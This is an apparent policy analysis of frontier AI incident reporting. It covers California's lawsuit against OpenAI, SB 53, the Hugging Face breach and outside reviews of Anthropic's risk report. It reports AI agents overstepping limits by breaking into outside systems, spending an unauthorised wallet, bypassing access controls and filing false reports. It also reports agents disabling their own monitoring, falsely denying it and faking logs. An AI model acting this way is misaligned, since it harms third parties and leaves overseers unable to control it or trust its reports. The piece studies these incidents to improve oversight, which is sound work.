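
California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. The claims rest on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Bonta wants a court to order changes at the company and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

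The complaint alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. Bonta says OpenAI responded to subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. No court has ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He cited OpenAI's published reports, stronger safeguards and new system for identifying misaligned behaviour, and said the company would keep working constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In the published reply, he does not dispute the figure of 80.

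### Nineteen cases and more than eighty

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its models misbehaving. This count and the attorney general's figure probably don't measure the same thing, so the gap of at least 61 doesn't show that the company concealed that many cases.

The published cases are examples of "misalignment", meaning that a model failed to follow instructions or did something its developer had not authorised and would not have wanted. The term covers a wide range of behaviour, including hiding a mistake, which a model can do without escaping anyone's control. OpenAI published the first six reports under its new disclosure system in September. One involved a model removing its "obligation to be subservient", Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Others involved models that hid mistakes or broke rules,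 according to Abdullahi (2026) in *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents*.

Bonta's figure is for losses of control during testing, which sounds narrower. If the 80 are all separate episodes, and some of the 19 published cases are not losses of control, then OpenAI has left more than 61 unpublished. But the introduction to the complaint doesn't define a loss of control or explain how the 80 were counted. If each test run was counted separately, one published case could account for several of the 80, and the gap would be smaller. The breach of Hugging Face alone involved hundreds of agents in multiple runs.

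The dates differ too. The 19 cases run from January to 6 October, while the admission that Bonta describes came at an unspecified time before the lawsuit. OpenAI could have found more cases in between. A proper comparison would require the list behind the 80, but the complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

A third number comes from a lawsuit that several nonprofits filed four days before California's. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI companies were reportedly investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of attacks and similar events. This figure covers several companies and combines different kinds of events, so it can't be compared with the other two.

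The published cases are clearer evidence of how slowly OpenAI noticed what its models had done. Most of the 19 happened in May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes four cases from June, three of which OpenAI found only in August or September. In one, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In another, which OpenAI rated critical, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

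A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not prevent this kind of delay. If the wallet episode of 26 June had qualified as a critical safety incident, OpenAI could have discovered it in September, reported it 15 days later and still complied. Tesla's late crash reports raise a related problem, but a crash usually leaves a damaged car and a police record. An agent that copies data from a website may leave no trace that anyone but its developer would recognise.

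### Victims who heard months later

The Australian government was one of these victims. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

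No frontier reporting duty is known to have contributed to that discovery. SB 53 would have required the developer to report the access only if the episode met the conditions for deception. Even if the developer had reported it to California, Australia might not have found out, because the law keeps reports confidential and does not require the developer to inform the victim.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents, in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

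If that assessment is right, the incidents fall outside SB 53's deception category, although the damage to the systems' owners may be as great as if the models had hidden what they were doing.

In October, Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *The Business Times*. The nonprofits' lawsuit also alleges that Claude bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so Haiku 4.5 may not have been trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

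Another OpenAI disclosure fits the deception category better than any of these. In October, the company reported that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, as Bonta noted in his lawsuit. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents were doing ordinary work, so the exception for evaluations would not apply. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation but suggested the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence. The duty to report the episode would depend mostly on whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, and OpenAI is the first to judge that. The company has not said publicly whether it filed a report.

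All of these disclosures came after the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI set up its disclosure page in response, and its investigators went back through old records. Anthropic's first announcement came nine days after OpenAI's. One company's public account of being hacked therefore seems likely to have prompted more discoveries in 2026 than any reporting law. To their credit, the companies have since published many events that the law probably did not require them to report. But a company can stop voluntary disclosures whenever they become inconvenient, and those that publish nothing attract less attention.

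### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This duty had its first public test in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first to receive that rating. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework then required special safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. The group could make this argument without a leak or an inspection of the model because the framework and the model's safety report were both public.

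OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said its tests and experts had found that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report.

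Critics questioned both parts of that defence. Calvin wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

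Outsiders could find the apparent gap by comparing the two documents, but they couldn't settle the dispute. Settling it would take a ruling on what the framework meant and, if OpenAI's reading is right, evidence about the model's autonomy that the company controls. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No finding against OpenAI has become public, so this is at most a possible catch. It would count as an actual catch if a court or the attorney general agreed with the Midas Project, because the published documents made the discrepancy visible.

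A framework can also be easy to comply with because it sets a high bar for harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. California's definition of catastrophe starts far lower, at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the legal duty as little more than adopting a safety plan of one's choice, not violating it and not lying about it.

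Even so, investigators can compare a company's conduct with its published promises. Bonta's lawsuit does this on a larger scale. It contrasts OpenAI's public assurances about secure sandboxes and robust monitoring with what happened in July, and alleges that the company broke its own internal policies.

### What may be in the confidential files

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes external reporting as part of its response to critical safety incidents. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but that does not establish that it sent a statutory report.

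New York's law takes effect in 2027, so the state could not have received a report under it in 2026. The EU's AI Office might have received one, because the escape could have qualified for reporting more easily under the EU's voluntary code of practice than in California, but no such report has become public. The California emergency office's statement about the Hugging Face breach concerned only that incident, so it does not rule out confidential reports about others.

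The first official information may come in January 2027, when California's emergency office is due to produce its first anonymised summary. If it lists several incidents the public had not heard of, SB 53 will have caught something. If it lists none, readers will have to work out whether no incident qualified or whether developers wrongly decided that theirs didn't. That would be easier if the summary gave the number of reports, the category of each and the time between the incident and its discovery, even without naming companies.

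## What does the record imply for the design of frontier reporting?

Most regulators that keep an AI registry struggle to find everyone who belongs on it. California's corrections department at first left out a program it had used for at least a decade, and nobody knows how many Chinese apps run on a registered model. Frontier developers are easier to find. In 2024 the US Commerce Department expected its reporting rule to apply to no more than 15 companies, and most such companies are well known. It is harder to learn what happens inside them, often before they release a model and without outside witnesses.

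Crash reporting and market supervision are therefore better guides for frontier reporting than lists of government algorithms, because both require a regulator to reconstruct an event from records. Those regulators can also check the records against a damaged car or an exchange's own copy of every order. But when an agent gets out of control on its developer's own network, the developer's logs may be the only evidence, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their logs.

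Rules for a few large developers also leave out a growing share of AI. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for independent incident reporting because capable models and agents now run outside the companies that made them. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, a frontier developer might have nothing to report.

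### Triggers that don't require a forecast

Under California's SB 53, a developer whose model deceives it has to decide whether the episode shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no AI breakout so far has clearly been reportable in California, New York or Illinois.

Arnold and Llerena would make developers report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody is harmed. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends including near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, defines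 these as events that could have caused harm but did not.

These proposals would bring in far more events, but some replace one judgement with another, because a company can still dispute whether an event was unexpected or could have caused harm. The triggers that work best in crash reporting are events like an air bag inflating. For an AI agent, the equivalents might be reaching a network its developer had closed to it, using a password nobody had given it or altering a monitoring log. An engineer can recognise any of these without estimating the chance of 50 deaths.

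One objection is that officials would receive too many trivial reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a borderline case. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and in May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. The episode did no damage, but a test had reached the live internet, as also happened in the hacking tests in which Claude models broke into real companies.

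Such cases could accumulate quickly. If a hypothetical company's agents carried out a million tasks a day and one in 100,000 crossed a forbidden boundary, the company would have 10 reportable events a day, or 3,650 a year. According to Inside Global Tech (2025), the 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warned that governments might lack the resources to monitor reports and that "adverse events" are hard to define. The US road safety regulator relaxed its deadlines for crash reports partly because its staff often took several days to follow up on them.

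Reporting rules should still cover minor events, since the recall of Avride's automated cars followed a series of mostly minor crashes. But the rules should sort events by urgency. Developers could report a break-in at another company immediately and group small events with the same cause in a regular report. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report written partly by GovAI researchers, counts this sorting among the choices that will shape California's system for years. Arnold and Llerena would let a regulator adjust the categories by rule, so that it could stop collecting reports on a type of failure once people understood it. However, companies would then lobby the regulator to remove categories that embarrass them.

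How soon a rule requires a report matters as much as which incidents it covers. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal before it told the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

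Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report later when a full report would interfere with containing an incident. This would suit most serious incidents, but the second report would have to be mandatory because SB 53 doesn't require a developer to correct its first one.

### Models that only the developer uses

Several proposals for registries and incident reporting apply at too late a stage to have covered the Hugging Face breach. The minimal registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed in 2024 would require developers to register a model before deploying it publicly. One of the two models in the breach was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it might never have appeared in such a registry. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) also covers incidents only after deployment. China's pre-launch tests apply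 when a company wants to open a service to the public.

Arnold and Llerena think the focus should move to models the public cannot use. Developers will usually be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models. The versions they run internally will tend to be more capable than the public ones and may have fewer safeguards, especially during tests of dangerous abilities. If developers also use these models to speed up their research, outsiders will fall further behind.

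SB 53 already does part of this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to go further. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require new models to be monitored, during training and evaluation, for serious incidents such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information.

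When a reporting deadline starts at discovery, a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. Compulsory monitoring would close that gap, but monitoring alone would not have prevented the July breach, since OpenAI's tool raised an alert on 27 June and staff let the test continue. A law would also have to specify what a developer must do after an alert, such as pausing the test until someone knows what the agents did.

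OpenAI says its stronger safeguards took "substantial engineering work", need meaningful amounts of computing power and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, told *Fortune* that such rules could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he said the protections might be necessary anyway. OpenAI made much the same argument about smaller companies in 2025, when it told California's governor that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not.

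The strength of this objection depends on who has to comply. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so extending those duties to internal monitoring would not burden a start-up. The objection is stronger against the recommendations that the Governor of California released in November 2026, which call for baseline standards for all AI companies, and for independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. A requirement that costs a large laboratory one per cent of its budget could ruin a company with 20 employees.

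Writing the reports takes comparatively little work. The US road safety regulator estimates that all the companies under its crash reporting order together need the equivalent of about ten full-time employees to comply. Most of the cost for AI developers would come from detecting incidents, which a company running powerful agents needs to be able to do whether or not it must report them.

### Regular reports as well as incident reports

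Some dangers develop gradually, with no single event to report. A company's models may take over more of its research, or staff may review a smaller share of agent activity as usage grows. Incident reports miss such changes, so Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports on internal models. They cite an argument by METR and other evaluators that a regular schedule also removes the temptation to rush an assessment just before a launch.

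McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or update their registry entries twice a year. Each entry would give the computing power used in training, the amount and source of the training data, the security measures, any test results and how the developer monitors the model after release. To limit the work, a developer could maintain entries for only the most capable models in each family. That limit would be risky for incident investigations, because a less capable model, which would have no entry, can also break into a website.

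Routine reports easily become uninformative. Indian brokers described their AI to the market regulator for almost six years before the regulator published a short table, and Dutch agencies listed almost only advantages in the field for arguments for and against an algorithm. A frontier developer asked to describe its "approach to oversight" would probably give a similarly uninformative answer. Numbers would be more useful, including how many tasks its agents performed, what share of those tasks it monitored, how many alerts staff investigated and how long incidents went unnoticed.

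Such figures would also help answer the fairest objection to incident reporting, that it penalizes the companies that look hardest for faults. Suppose two developers each run a million agent tasks. The first monitors all of them and finds 40 violations, while the second monitors a tenth and finds 10. The first appears four times as bad. But if the second developer's monitored tasks are typical, it had about 100 violations and missed about 90. Car makers whose vehicles automatically report crashes are at the same disadvantage against makers that wait for customers to complain.

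Arnold and Llerena also warn that if a company has to report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company gains by making it less rigorous or skipping it. They propose minimum requirements, and suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports so that none suffers for uncovering a problem. Anonymising the filings themselves would go too far, because the regulator wouldn't know which company to question, but the published version could be anonymised and combined.

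### What outsiders found in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best available example of what an outside check adds to a developer's own account. Among other risks, it covers the possibility that AI could speed up AI research so much that safety measures fall behind. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI.

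In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it put the central estimate just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the confidential version, calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

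The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny. The public wording understated the acceleration by leaving out how close Anthropic was to its own threshold, which was the main thing a reader needed to know, although the wording was consistent with the company's central estimate. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

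METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with its researchers. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The data on unreleased models made it untenable to argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue this.

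In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for, among other things, counting a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, as it found the report's own evidence inadequate.

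### The power to demand records

METR made these discoveries because Anthropic gave it access. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It could also have vetoed publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed another part of the August report for METR, although it redacted nothing from that review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have shown that they can work with outside reviewers by taking part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but a developer with something to hide can decline the next invitation.

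Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have legal powers to investigate because nobody can list in advance every detail that will matter after an incident. GovAI recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and rules on which data developers must preserve. The preservation rules have to come first, because a company can't hand over logs it has already deleted. The regulator could tell that Cruise's crash report was false because it had a video to compare it with.

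The EU is the first to test such powers on a frontier developer. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, but that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. This is the closest a frontier reporting regime has come so far to catching something. However, the breach was already public, so the office caught only an incomplete filing, and it is unclear whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach at all.

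California's November recommendations would rely heavily on independent verification. The state has recently passed two laws that prepare for this, one on organisations that assess AI for safety and one that creates a registry of AI auditors. Auditors' independence depends on who chooses and pays them. New York City lets employers hire the auditors of their own recruitment software, and state officials later found potential violations of the city's auditor independence rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on aviation to argue for independent investigation authorities, and warns against giving the same actors several roles.

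Specialists are also scarce. One writer of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of the paper's advisers has joined OpenAI. Moves like these give an agency expertise it badly needs, but they also mean inspectors will often have worked with the people they inspect.

Companies will probably object to inspection mainly because it could expose their secrets. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers, which is a legitimate worry even for people who want more oversight. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could also help an attacker. US trading firms raised similar fears about their source code and helped defeat a rule that would have given a regulator access to it without a subpoena. Bank supervision suggests a compromise in which examiners read sensitive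 records and test results but keep them confidential. Mowshowitz proposes that Congress subpoena the full evidence on Anthropic's research.

Too much secrecy would make the information less useful. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' internal risk assessments, because a state agency that learns of a threat to national security can do little about it alone. According to Hoefer, a White House task force announced in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. But no federal law clearly requires developers to comply.

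The case for inspection will get stronger if states use the information to restrict development. California's November recommendations would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Officials could hardly enforce such a cap if only the company could measure how fast its research was moving.

Even a complete investigation helps only if someone acts on it. Sidhu and colleagues stress that collecting reports alone does not reduce risk. GovAI therefore wants developers to submit a plan for fixing each failure, regulators to check that developers follow the plan, and the whole industry to learn from the failure.

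### Channels for employees and victims

When only a developer's staff witness an incident, they are the most likely source of a report that the company would prefer not to file. SB 53 protects only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who maintains the test environment could be the first to see an agent leave it and still not be protected. Extending protection to all staff and contractors would fix this.

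Wider protection would lead to some mistaken accusations, and some employees might reveal more than they need to. Giving employees a confidential channel to a regulator limits both problems better than leaving them to choose between staying silent and going to the press.

Victims also need a way to report incidents. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI understood what its agents had done, so a rule that relies on developers to discover incidents misses some of the best evidence. California does not have to review reports from the public, but it could at least commit to reviewing every report from an organisation whose systems an agent has entered. Those reports would also have to reach the reviewers. New York City's complaints line lost most of the test calls that auditors made about the hiring law.

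The victim of an incident caused by an AI agent often can't tell whose agent it was. GovAI recommends more reliable attribution, which would make agents traceable in the way that identifiers on orders make trading algorithms traceable. Labels on agents would have helped Hugging Face contact the right company sooner. They would work best for accidents, though, because an agent capable of faking its logs might also remove its label.

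GovAI also suggests piloting a "safe harbor" that would give developers some protection from penalties if they report early and candidly. Aviation is again the model, because it separates reporting safety problems from assigning blame. But a company could use such protection to escape responsibility for recklessness by confessing to it. The protection would therefore have to exclude false reports and deliberate delay, and it could not block claims by victims.

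With those exclusions, a safe harbour in California would protect companies less than it appears to. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and a large developer has more to fear from private lawsuits or from a case like the one the attorney general brought against OpenAI under older laws. A company's lawyers probably wouldn't advise it to report early unless the pilot limited how the state could use the company's own report in such a case.
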